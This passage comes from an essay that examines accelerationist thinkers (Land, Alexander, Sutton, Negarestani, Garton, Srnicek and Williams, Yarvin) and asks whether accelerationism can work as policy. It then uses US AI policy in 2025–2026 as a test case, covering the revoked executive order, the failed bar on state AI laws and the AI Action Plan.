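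Land's argument from competition is stronger. He thinks a machine that puts all its resources into improving itself will defeat one that diverts any to other goals. If two machines start out equal, and one reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a step while the other uses a little to make paperclips and grows by 9 percent, the first will be about two and a half times as large after a hundred steps. But a paperclip maximizer can anticipate this, reinvest everything as well, and put off making clips until it is safe to start.

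If the machine always has rivals, it may keep making itself stronger for the sake of paperclips it never makes. An observer couldn't then distinguish it from the machine Land admires. Bostrom would be right that its goal is paperclips, but it would behave as Land describes. If one machine wins, or the rivals strike a lasting deal, it can stop expanding and start making paperclips. The practical dispute therefore depends on whether the competition ever ends, which can't be determined from Bostrom's thesis or Omohundro's drives.

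Land makes another argument in "Will-to-Think", which applies better to people than to paperclip machines. Yudkowsky imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Land changes the pill to one that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't understand without taking it. If Gandhi refuses this pill, he protects values he might have outgrown by thinking harder.

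Nick Land imagines a pill that would make someone much more intelligent but might change their values in unpredictable ways. A paperclip machine could decide whether to take it by comparing the expected number of clips, but people's values aren't exact enough for that. In *Book review Xenosystems*, jessicata says that Land's argument defeats the simple view that intelligence should serve the values people already have, since people have to think about those values and change them before they apply to the real world. For instance, a person who believes in fairness has to work out whether it covers foreigners or animals. But she can examine each step and go back if it looks wrong, which neither taking the pill nor handing the world to a machine would allow.

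### Scott Alexander's gardener

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepted much of Land's picture of blind competition but drew the opposite conclusion. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), he uses Moloch, a god who demands child sacrifice, as a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off even though nobody wants that result.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning 1,000 dollars a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm a dollar a month, so if they all pollute, none of them makes any money. A filter costs 300 dollars a month, so if everyone uses one, each farm makes 700. A farmer who switches his off makes 999, while the others make 699, so they are tempted to do the same. Once 400 have switched off their filters, the polluters make 600 each and the rest make 300. Everyone is now worse off than when they all filtered, but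 any single farmer still does better by polluting.

Alexander thinks competition would sacrifice everything people value if nothing held it back. Spare resources, the physical limits of human beings, the need to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate all help restrain it for now. An employer can't make people work twenty-four hours a day, for example, because they would collapse. Machines don't need sleep, so technology may remove that limit and others. He cites Bostrom's picture of a future full of economic marvels with nobody left to enjoy them, like a Disneyland without children.

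Land thinks intelligence should win this contest. Alexander wants to end it, which he thinks only something more powerful than the competitors can do. He hopes for a superintelligence with human values that would tend the world as a gardener tends a garden. If such a superintelligence ended the contest, Land's prediction that only self-improvement can survive would fail too.

Alexander's remedy requires a lot of trust in one machine. People disagree about human values, and a gardener with a slightly wrong idea of them would have no rival strong enough to correct it. Smaller remedies sometimes work. On the lake, a monthly fine of $300 would be enough, since a lone polluter would make $699 instead of the $700 he makes by filtering. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer without creating a world ruler. Alexander knows that people can coordinate, but he doubts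 that they can keep doing so against competitors who grow more capable.

### What would make a successor worth having

Some AI researchers think humans should prepare to hand over power. The best known is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and reward. He argues that no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and take it beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power. He therefore thinks succession by machines or enhanced humans is inevitable, and suggests that people could regard these successors as their offspring and be proud of them.

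Sutton's argument doesn't show that the successors would be good, and an inevitable outcome can still be undesirable. Others put more weight on the value of intelligence. *Paperclips can't fight back*, a LessWrong post, quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects the "dumb" matter of the universe to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" and calls this the universe's ultimate destiny.

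The paperclip maximizer is a problem for Kurzweil's view, because it might be more intelligent than all of humanity and still turn the galaxy into paperclips. A successor worth having would need something besides intelligence. Consciousness is an obvious candidate, since it is hard to see what would be good about a civilization that nobody experiences. But consciousness wouldn't be enough, because a conscious machine might be miserable. Some people would also want successors to carry on things that humans care about, such as music, friendship or curiosity.

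Sutton's comparison of AI with children assumes that machines would have feelings and good values. Parents know that their children can feel, and they spend years teaching them. There is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, and engineers can't yet reliably give one the values they intend. Anyone who wants good successors therefore has a reason to find out what they would be like before giving them power. They would also need a separate argument for letting machines replace people, since parents who want children don't usually want to be killed by them.

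### Negarestani's case against Land

In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani uses "the inhuman" for people's power to revise themselves, including their idea of what a human being is. He doesn't defend humanity as it is. He sees the inhuman as working through argument and correction, whereas for Land it comes from outside and overwhelms people. The difference matters for machine successors because Negarestani thinks the status of being human isn't limited to biological beings. A machine could acquire it if it could give reasons, accept criticism and hold itself to standards. People would then owe the machine recognition and would be wrong to enslave it.

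Negarestani applies the same standard to Land, who says that self-improving intelligence will outcompete everything else. Negarestani replies that winning doesn't justify the result. An invasive weed can spread across a garden without being the best plant in it, and its success doesn't show which of its traits helped or whether it would have spread in different soil. To defend growth as an improvement, Land has to say what has improved and give reasons that other people can dispute.

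Land also argues that people really want a superior mind, which he calls Pythia after the oracle at Delphi, because it would help with anything else they want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen instead of writing. This reply is decisive, because people may have good reasons to build a superior mind as a means, but those reasons disappear if the mind prevents them from getting what they wanted it for.

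Negarestani is less convincing when he says that intelligence nobody can make intelligible isn't intelligence. He may reserve the word for beings that answer to reasons, but a paperclip machine could still defeat those beings. Bostrom avoids the problem by using "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning, since a system that fails every standard of reason may still be powerful. "A Darkness unto Itself", a more recent Triple Ampersand essay, accepts that today's systems may become more capable of acting without becoming rational in Negarestani's sense. His argument therefore gives people a standard for judging machines, but no assurance that the machines will meet it.

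### Who may consent for everyone else

Even if a successor met every standard, somebody would have to decide to give it power. A laboratory that built a machine likely to replace humanity would be imposing a risk on about 8 billion people, few of whom have been asked. Similarly, a patient may accept a risky drug for herself, but that doesn't entitle her to put it in her neighbours' water. A majority vote would be a better way to decide than the laboratory's own judgement, but it wouldn't give the majority a right to have the minority killed.

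Supporters of succession can point out that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, and that every generation gives way to the next without a vote. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks all great changes need unanimous consent. But old people usually die of age or illness, not because the young decided to remove them, and they can pass on their homes and institutions to people they helped raise. Succession would be easier to defend if people could refuse to take part and still have enough land and energy to live out their lives safely.

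Gradual disempowerment makes consent harder to judge, because people might accept every step. A firm buys a better accounting system, a lonely man prefers his AI companion to the neighbours, and a minister lets a program draft the budget. Each may have chosen sensibly, and an economist could say that their choices reveal what they wanted. Negarestani thinks Land relies on this use of revealed preference, and rejects it because it treats people's choices as consent after the system has restricted their options. A firm that buys the accounting system to avoid bankruptcy hasn't agreed to a world run by machines. Like the fish farmers on Alexander's lake, its owners may prefer a different outcome that they can't reach by acting alone.

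## Whether accelerationism can be a policy position

People can sometimes use a policy to get what they can't get by acting alone, as Alexander's fish farmers would if they agreed on a fine. Accelerationists disagree about whether people can do this for the economy as a whole. Some have a programme, while others think having one is a mistake. A third group says nobody can stop the process but still asks people to support it.

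### Five conditions

The five conditions below are a test devised for this comparison, not one that any of these writers proposed. Suppose a town council is considering a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour outside a school. For the limit to count as a policy position:

1. Somebody must be able to act on it. The council can set a limit, whereas nobody can act on the date of the next eclipse.
2. That person or body needs an instrument, here a road sign and a fine. "Drive safely" is only a hope until somebody attaches something to it.
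3. Using the instrument must make a difference to the outcome. If cars would hit just as many children without the limit, the council has only bought a sign.
4. There must be a goal by which people can judge success, such as half as many injuries within three years. Without one, supporters can count any result as a victory.
5. Supporters must be able to name a circumstance in which they would revise it. They are choosing with incomplete information, and people who would keep a policy whatever happened can't learn from its results.

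The five conditions don't determine whether a policy is good or a view is true. A plan to double the number of accidents could meet all five, and astronomers' predictions of eclipses are very reliable even though they fail them.

A follower of Land could object that the test is rigged. Comparing results with a goal and then correcting course is what a thermostat does, so accelerationism can pass only if it is a form of control. That is true, but every policy, including deregulation, is a form of control in this sense. Someone who rejects all control may still describe the world correctly, but has no policy to propose to a legislature.

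### Unconditional accelerationism refuses the test

Vincent Garton, one of the bloggers behind unconditional accelerationism, accepted that consequence in a 2017 essay, "Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis". Praxis is the Marxist term for putting a theory into practice, and its standard question is "What is to be done?", the title of a pamphlet by Lenin. Garton thought people who ask it assume that human beings can direct the process. In the essay's central passage, which Matt Colquhoun of the blog Xenogothic reprints in the *U/Acc Primer*, Garton offers only two answers, "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go."

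Garton denies that this means doing nothing. "Do nothing" would be another answer to Lenin's question, and he calls it the most tedious one. An unconditional accelerationist may pursue whatever she finds good, right or interesting, as long as she realizes that her actions mainly serve ends other than her own. She could, for example, spend her life campaigning for a hospital. Garton would object only if she thought she was steering capitalism.

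Edmund Berger's version is narrower. In Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis*, he says the view opposes collective intervention rather than action in general. He thinks societies are becoming too complex for any collective body to steer, and illustrates this with the homeostat, a machine the British cybernetician Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. It keeps changing its own settings until it reaches a stable state. Four connected homeostats with 25 possible states each have 25⁴, or about 390,000, combinations, and can settle within a couple of seconds. A hundred have about 10¹⁴⁰ combinations, and searching through those would take far longer than the age of the universe.

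The calculation assumes every homeostat is connected to every other. If the hundred are divided into 25 groups of four that barely affect one another, there are only about 10 million combinations to search, and the groups could settle one after another in under a minute. Societies are often organized this way. For example, a town can repair its water pipes without first getting every school and bakery to agree.

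Berger acknowledges that planners could make a society more stable by reducing its connections. He says they would have to restrict the movement of people, goods and money and suppress new technology, and he doubts they could keep it up. This shows that some kinds of control have serious drawbacks, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. A government could still decide which restrictions were worth the drawbacks.

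He also says that collective control becomes impossible "in the long-run". A commenter on his essay calls this a claim about the nature of things "masquerading as practical concern". Even if control eventually fails, people who would benefit from it now still have a reason to maintain it.

Colquhoun defends anti-praxis by arguing that asking what to do with accelerationism is like asking for a praxis of the theory of gravity, which might amount to jumping up and down. But engineers use the theory of gravity to work out how much weight a bridge must carry and how fast a satellite must travel to stay in orbit. If accelerationists have a true theory of capitalism, people should similarly be able to use it to judge which reforms would last and which would fail.

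In a later essay, Xenogothic calls anti-praxis a "de-institutionalised practice", meaning that people should follow their instincts and let institutions adapt to them. The essay's example is marriage, which has loosened over the past century as people have found other ways to live together. Some of that happened without a plan, but people also organized to change the laws on divorce and homosexuality, and in many countries they won. The history of marriage therefore includes much of the collective action that Berger thinks is doomed.

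Berger recommends some actions to individuals, including exit and agorism, which means trading in untaxed and unregulated markets. He thinks these further the process. If so, individuals can affect the process, and it isn't clear why a million of them acting together could not.

The commenter also raises a difficulty he attributes to Ray Brassier, which is that Land offers tactics without a strategy, so somebody else may supply the strategy. If most people stop trying to steer, a small group may do it without their knowledge. Garton could answer that the small group would be fooling itself too, but the group could do other people a lot of harm without controlling capitalism as a whole.

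### Left accelerationists want more control

In their *Manifesto*, Srnicek and Williams call for "a Promethean politics of maximal mastery over society and its environment". They think planners can achieve this without predicting everything, by estimating a range of likely outcomes, trying something, and adjusting as they learn. This is much closer to an engineer's idea of control than to Land's idea of escape.

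Srnicek and Williams think Land confuses speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves fast but always in the same direction, and it wastes inventive people on patent wars and slightly better gadgets. They cite the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 forecast that his grandchildren's generation would work about three hours a day. Technology advanced, but working hours never fell that far. They conclude that society needs to redirect technology as well as develop it.

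Srnicek and Williams's favourite precedent is Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's government began building in Chile in 1971. State-run factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer checked them for unusual changes. If a factory couldn't correct a problem within a set time, the system alerted the level above. Their example of an accelerationist economy is therefore a negative feedback system, like a thermostat. Cybersyn ended with the military coup of 1973, and they blame its failure on the political and technical limits of the time.

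They also propose three modest policy instruments. They want to found institutions that develop a new economic ideology, as the Mont Pelerin Society did for free-market economists from 1947. They also want to bring the media closer to popular control and rebuild the power of workers whose jobs are too scattered and insecure for traditional unions. They acknowledge that all three need money. None of this requires a runaway process, and an ordinary socialist party could adopt all of it.

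The least satisfactory part of Srnicek and Williams's argument is their account of democracy. They define it by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or discussion, and they say that secrecy and exclusion sometimes have a place. Political movements do need some secrecy. A union, for example, can't negotiate well if the employer knows the lowest offer it would accept. But the people a plan hurts are usually the first to know that it has gone wrong, and they have less chance of getting it changed if they can't vote the planners out. Srnicek and Williams are ready to discard any tactic that stops working, but they need to explain who decides that it has stopped working.

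Noys complains that accelerationists turned technology into a myth and lost sight of who controls it. That is fair to Land but less fair to the *Manifesto*, which is largely about who should control technology. Srnicek and Williams became more practical in their 2015 book *Inventing the Future*, which calls for full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income. A voter could support these demands without having heard of accelerationism. According to Xenogothic, Garton attacked this turn as "managerialism", and Land said that left accelerationism had turned back into traditional socialist politics. Both meant this as criticism, but a parliament could enact the demands that make the later programme look traditional.

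### A state run as a company

Land came closest to designing an institution himself in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), an essay that builds on the blog posts Yarvin wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin called his system neocameralism, after the cameralists who advised Prussia's rulers on administration. He treats a state as a business that owns a country. Investors elect a board that hires and fires the managers, and each share carries one vote. The residents are customers under a rule that Land shortens to "No voice, free exit," meaning that they have no vote but can leave if they dislike the service.

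The argument for this begins with the short time horizons of elected politicians. Suppose a state forest can yield 10 million dollars a year indefinitely, or 60 million if somebody cuts it all down at once. A politician with four years left in office gets 40 million by waiting and 60 million by cutting. An owner who can invest money at 5 percent would value the permanent income at 200 million, and so would keep the trees. Land takes this contrast between owners and caretakers from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, and it describes a real weakness of elected governments.

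Land's next step is to turn existing political influence into property. Somebody would work out what every official, judge, journalist, professor and voter could charge for political favours, then give each of them shares of that value. The owners could appoint a chief executive to maximize the state's long-term value. The proposal leaves out who would do the valuing and why officials with armies and courts behind them would accept the result. In *Patchwork*, Moldbug (2008) imagines a world where tens or even hundreds of thousands of such states compete for residents.

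Exit from these states would work by negative feedback. Residents leave a badly run state, its income falls, and its managers correct their mistakes. Smith and Burrows (2021), in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, note Land's complaint that democracy replaces such fast signals with slow ones. He may be right that elections are slow. But when he has to say how a government should work, he proposes a negative feedback system, the same kind of control he criticizes in governors and thermostats.

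The threat of residents leaving restrains a state's managers only to the extent that those residents are able to move. Suppose a similar state next door charges 10,000 dollars a year in taxes, and moving there would cost a family 30,000 in lost wages and moving expenses. If the family expects to stay ten years, its present state can charge almost 13,000 a year before moving would save the family money. A family that owns a farm or cares for an elderly parent may put up with much higher taxes. People who leave also need somewhere to go. If a retired nurse's medical care costs more than she pays in tax, her own state would profit from losing her and no other state would profit from taking her in.

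The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His 1970 book warned that exit can remove the people most likely to force an improvement, which is a problem for Land's argument. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so they no longer complained about the trains, and the government covered the railway's losses. Similarly, a corporate state might lose its most capable critics and still fund itself comfortably from the people who couldn't leave.

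Singapore, one of Yarvin's own examples, gives its voters some voice, although he describes it as having no meaningful democracy. After the ruling party's share of the vote fell to about 60 percent in 2011, the government built more public housing and tightened its rules on foreign workers. It was never close to losing power, but it evidently learned something from the election that it hadn't learned from people moving abroad.

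Critics mostly object that nobody could hold the chief executive to the rules. The Dispatch points out that a company's chief executive works under a government that protects the staff's rights, including the right to quit. A sovereign company would have no government above it. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* adds that the shareholders would need regular elections, much like the ones Yarvin despises, and that a few rich people could buy the shares and turn the state into an oligarchy.

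Land's own premises strengthen this objection. He agrees with Yarvin that no constitution can bind a sovereign power, because whoever holds the power also decides what the constitution means. By the same reasoning, a company charter cannot guarantee free exit. A chief executive with a loyal police force could close the border and stop paying dividends, and neither the residents nor the shareholders could sue. Yarvin proposes weapons that work only with cryptographic codes, which the board could withhold from a disobedient executive. Smith and Burrows note that the design also relies on extensive surveillance. The board would therefore have to trust the people who maintain the codes and cameras, and a guard who could bypass the lock on his rifle would have little reason to obey the board.

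Synthetic Zero's *Patchwork as Real World Vectors* (2019) is sympathetic but would restore some voice to residents by treating them as stakeholders who could claim shares or a part in particular decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* argues that Yarvin has moved the other way and now reassures people about real strongmen who have adopted none of his safeguards. In September 2025, Yarvin debated the economist Glen Weyl in Open to Debate's *Should the U.S. Be Ruled by a CEO Dictator?*, arguing in favor of a CEO-style dictator.

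### How the variants do

Effective accelerationists can act on their views, since many of them build or fund AI, and they can lobby against regulation. But Verdon's goal of more intelligence and consciousness across the universe can't guide a budget, and Andreessen's position leaves no room for revision because he opposes slowing AI under any circumstances.

Policy accelerationists can most easily show that their view is a policy position. A minister could cut the approval period for data centres from three years to one, aim for a stated rise in output within five years, and promise to restore the old rules if household electricity bills rose by more than a tenth. This is plainly a policy, though whether it would be wise depends on evidence that philosophy can't supply.

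| Variant | Who acts | Instrument | Makes a difference? | Goal | When to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Individuals only | None for a group | Denied | None | Never |
| Land's process | Nobody | None | At most a delay | None | Never |
| Left | A movement still to be built | Planning, media, organizing | Yes | Less work; self-mastery | Tactics only |
| Corporate state | Board and chief executive | Ownership | Yes | Shareholder value | Managers, not the design |
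| Effective | Builders, investors, lobbyists | Building, opposing rules | Yes, unless the outcome is fixed | Too vague | None given |
| Policy | Governments | Laws, permits, spending | Yes | Growth or security | If supporters name one |

The corporate state does surprisingly well as a policy position, but only if one already exists. It has the clearest goal in the table because a share price is easy to read. That goal could still be the wrong one, as it would be for the retired nurse.

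### Why urge on what nobody can stop?

The column about making a difference is the most problematic, because many accelerationists say the outcome is fixed. Ancient philosophers called a version of this puzzle the lazy argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor.

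The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marxists in a similar way in "Historical Inevitability and Revolutionary Agency", a chapter of his 1988 book *History, Labour, and Freedom*. Marxists had called socialism inevitable while asking workers to fight for it, which looked inconsistent. Cohen distinguished two kinds of inevitability. An event may be bound to happen whatever people do, like an eclipse, or because of what people are bound to do. Marxists could believe that the revolution was inevitable in the second sense, because capitalism would give enough workers good reason to join it and their fighting would help make it inevitable.

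If the revolution needs 3,000 workers and 5,000 are certain to come, one more makes no difference to whether it succeeds. She needs another reason to go, such as making it quicker or less bloody. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development, but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

Cohen's distinction helps accelerationists only if they hold the second kind of view, that the process will continue because investors, engineers and governments will keep choosing it. This is more plausible than comparing capitalism to an eclipse, but it is a prediction about choices, and people sometimes choose differently when their reasons change. It also doesn't give anyone a reason to want the process. In a passage that Colquhoun quotes, the philosopher Pete Wolfendale says that even the most determinist Marx would have rejected the step from "this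 will happen" to "we should speed it up". Accelerationists who want to take that step have at least three replies.

One argument is that advocacy is part of the process of acceleration, since a prediction can act as a hyperstition, the kind of self-fulfilling fiction that fascinated Nick Land's circle. For example, in 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers and their suppliers later built the forecast into shared plans, so each firm invested on the assumption that the others would be ready on time. For decades this helped the forecast come true.

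Many fictions that people confidently promote never become real. Since 2008 the Seasteading Institute, with early funding from the investor Peter Thiel, has promoted floating cities that could secede from existing states. Smith and Burrows describe this imagined future as "almost entirely impracticable". Its supporters believed in it and paid for research, but people also need a reason to live at sea.

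Suppose a project needs 60 of 100 investors, and a prophet tries to win them over by calling it inevitable. If 70 would invest anyway, his prophecy makes no difference. If 30 would invest and he persuades another 10, the project still fails. If 50 would invest and he persuades another 10, the project succeeds because of him. But in that case it wasn't inevitable before he spoke, and a critic could have stopped it by dissuading one of the 60. An advocate can therefore use hyperstition to change an outcome, but only while that outcome is still open.

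A stricter fatalist could say that accelerationists don't choose to advocate acceleration, because capital produces their writings as it produces everything else. The same would then be true of their critics' writings. Even if accelerationist writing is part of the process it describes, that isn't a reason to favor the process.

Another reply, which Nietzsche gave, is that the destination is fixed and only the timing is open. This meets the condition about making a difference, because a few years can matter enormously to the people alive during them. But inevitability alone is not a reason to hurry, because whether to hurry depends on what is coming. Everyone will die, and people pay doctors a great deal to delay it. A cure that is certain to arrive is worth bringing forward, but if a weapon is just as certain to arrive, Buterin's case for building defences first applies.

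The last reply is that policy can affect only who benefits. If a railway is coming through a valley whatever the villagers do, they may still influence where the stations go, who owns the land beside them and how much the company pays for the fields the line crosses. Much of left accelerationism takes this view, since Srnicek and Williams want to keep the machinery that capitalism built and change whom it serves. Governments that expect AI to arrive anyway often reason in the same way about which country will have it first.

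Mark Fisher, in a lecture that Xenogothic quotes, compared the economy to the weather. Experts can forecast it and profit from their forecasts, but nobody could have wished the 2008 financial crisis away. He was right about that, but governments and central banks then rescued many of the banks, which changed who lost money and who kept it. Policy can therefore affect the economy in a way that it can't affect the weather.

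This reply gives people a reason to bargain, but not always a reason to go faster. A clerk who expects software to replace her may want retraining or a share in the savings without wanting the software to arrive sooner. The villagers may even get a better price by delaying the railway for a year. Anyone who agrees with Land that humanity is only a temporary host can't give this reply, because eventually nobody would be left to receive the benefits.

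### What accelerationists would have to give up

For accelerationism to become policy, its supporters would have to drop the claim that nobody can steer AI development. They needn't claim that anyone controls the whole economy, only that someone can influence part of it. A council's speed limit outside a school can work even though the council doesn't control traffic across the country. But supporters would also have to accept that their opponents can use the same means to slow AI development down.

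To hold a policy position, accelerationists would also have to stop treating speed as good in itself. A hospital might ask its regulator to approve AI tools for reading scans within six months instead of two years, so that doctors find more cancers early. If the tools turned out to miss more tumours than the old method, the hospital should want approvals to slow down, because faster approvals would no longer help doctors find those cancers.

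Land would find this timid, and the hospital's proposal loses most of what made accelerationism exciting. It contains no prediction about the fate of humanity, and people who favour strict regulation might support it too. Its supporters would also have to show a sceptical patient that the scans were better, rather than tell her that the future was coming anyway.

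## United States AI policy in 2025 and 2026 as a test case

In January 2025 a US administration took office that wanted AI built faster and regulated less. Journalists soon called its approach accelerationist, and some critics traced it to the writers and technologists discussed so far. Its record is a practical test of policy accelerationism, and it also shows that a government trying to move quickly often ends up using more of its power.

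### From Biden's order to Paris

President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to the legal reference site Counsel Stack. Biden's order, signed in October 2023, had among other things required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he told his advisers to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

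The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Dominance is a different goal from speed because it depends on rank. A country can stay ahead by developing AI faster or by slowing its rivals, and Trump's administration has tried both.

Trump also kept more of Biden's AI policy than his speeches suggested. In his last week in office, Biden had signed an order to help companies build data centres and power supplies for AI. Trump left it in force for six months, then replaced it with his own order on the same subject.

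Vice President JD Vance presented the policy at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Deseret News (2025) reported that he refused to sign the summit's final statement. In his best-known line, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), he said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and he then said that the way to win was by building, naming power plants and chip factories.

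Vance also promised that AI "will never replace human beings", whereas Land expects it to replace them and Verdon looks forward to intelligence moving into machines. Vance was telling workers that AI would make them more productive, as politicians usually say of new machines.

### The bar on state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so states were writing most of the rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws already in force and nearly 1,000 more pending.

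In the Senate, the bill's sponsors attached the bar to federal broadband funding, but estimates of the amount at stake differed. Reason magazine reported that the 5 June version applied to $500 million of new funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who led the opposition, said the 25 June wording still held $42 billion hostage. An equal split among fifty states would give each $10 million under the first figure and $840 million under the second. A state could probably afford to give up $10 million to keep its AI laws, but few governors would give up $840 million.

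Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the proposed bar on state AI regulation would undermine state laws protecting children online. She and Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the bar, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

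The 99-1 vote exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium on state AI regulation was among senators. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), a handful of Republicans had been enough to defeat it, because their party had a slim majority and the Democrats were united. Once the outcome was clear, other Republicans had little reason to go on record supporting it. The Republicans who opposed it worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Opposition outside Congress was broad. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

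The proposed bar on state AI rules was the most purely deregulatory measure of 2025 and 2026, because it offered no federal rules to replace them. It failed even though the president's party controlled Congress.

### A plan for building

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, opens with a promise to remove "red tape". Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hindered AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was to review investigations begun under Biden to see whether they burdened innovation. Agencies that award AI funding were to consider how strictly each state regulated the technology.

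Those proposals take up a small part of the document. The plan has thirty headings under three main divisions. Two, on red tape and construction permits, are mainly about removing rules, and three are about tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. This count is crude, because one repealed rule may matter more than ten new programmes, but it gives a fair idea of how much of the plan requires the government to act.

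The administration wanted to open federal land to data centres and prevent power plants from closing early. Officials would help assemble packages of American chips, models and software for friendly countries. In a national emergency, the military would have first claim on computing power. To keep chips away from adversaries, officials would explore using location checks built into the chips.

Some of the plan would please people who worry about AI. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. Government experts would test the most advanced models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons. Laboratories with federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and the plan calls for enforcing this requirement rather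 than relying on voluntary promises. The DNA proposal fits Buterin's view that defences should be built first.

Trump signed three orders alongside the plan. They dealt with permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and what he called "woke AI" in the federal government, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* by CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. The third order used the government's purchasing power by requiring companies that sold language models to federal agencies to keep them free of what the administration regarded as ideological bias. Companies did not have to sell to the government, but it is such a large customer that its requirements can change products without a new law.

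The White House collected companies' praise for the plan in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Arm, which designs chips, singled out data centres and exports, both of which increase demand for chips. In November the administration added the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific research at government laboratories. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) includes it in a list of federal actions.

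### Suing the states

Trump returned to state laws on 11 December 2025, after at least two attempts in Congress to stop them had failed. He can't cancel a state law by signing an order. Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption, and courts can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he therefore looked for other people who could act:

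- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to sue states over their AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to list the "onerous" laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider withholding grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The agency that regulates communications would consider a federal standard for what AI developers must disclose, which would override conflicting state rules.
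- Trump's advisers would draft a law for Congress. It had to leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

The exception for children addressed one of the objections that had defeated the bar in July. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expected the initiative to face legal hurdles and called its full impact uncertain. The threat of a lawsuit can still discourage a legislature, even if the state would have won.

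Trump's main complaint was that companies would have to follow fifty different sets of rules, and it has some merit. If twenty states pass different laws and each costs a start-up 20,000 dollars in legal work, the start-up pays 400,000 dollars. One equally strict federal law might cost it 20,000. This supports replacing the twenty laws with a federal one, but not removing them without a replacement.

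He also objected to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to produce false results. He told the FTC to explain when a state that makes a model alter "truthful outputs" is requiring companies to deceive their customers. But it isn't always clear which outputs are truthful. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) describes a program that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It assigned Black patients half as much extra care as equally sick white patients, because it predicted what patients would cost and hospitals had spent less on Black patients. The program could have been accurate about costs but wrong about who was ill, and a state that made hospitals correct it would have made its results more truthful about illness. Smith's opinion piece isn't neutral, since she studies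 bias in AI and wants states to require audits for it, but the example is good.

Trump's advisers published their proposals for Congress on 20 March 2026. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that the proposals are not binding and contain no instructions for agencies. They would stop states from regulating AI development, restricting the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or holding developers liable when somebody else uses their models to break the law. For example, a state couldn't make a developer pay if a fraudster used the developer's model to empty people's bank accounts.

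CSET suspects that the administration wants Congress to bar the states from regulating these areas and then not regulate them itself. That would be deregulation, although it would require an act of Congress. The proposals also contain very little about the risks of the most advanced systems, beyond a recommendation that agencies understand and plan for potential dangers to national security. Two days earlier, Blackburn had published her own draft, which would have given AI developers a legal duty of care.

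### Alarm over Mythos

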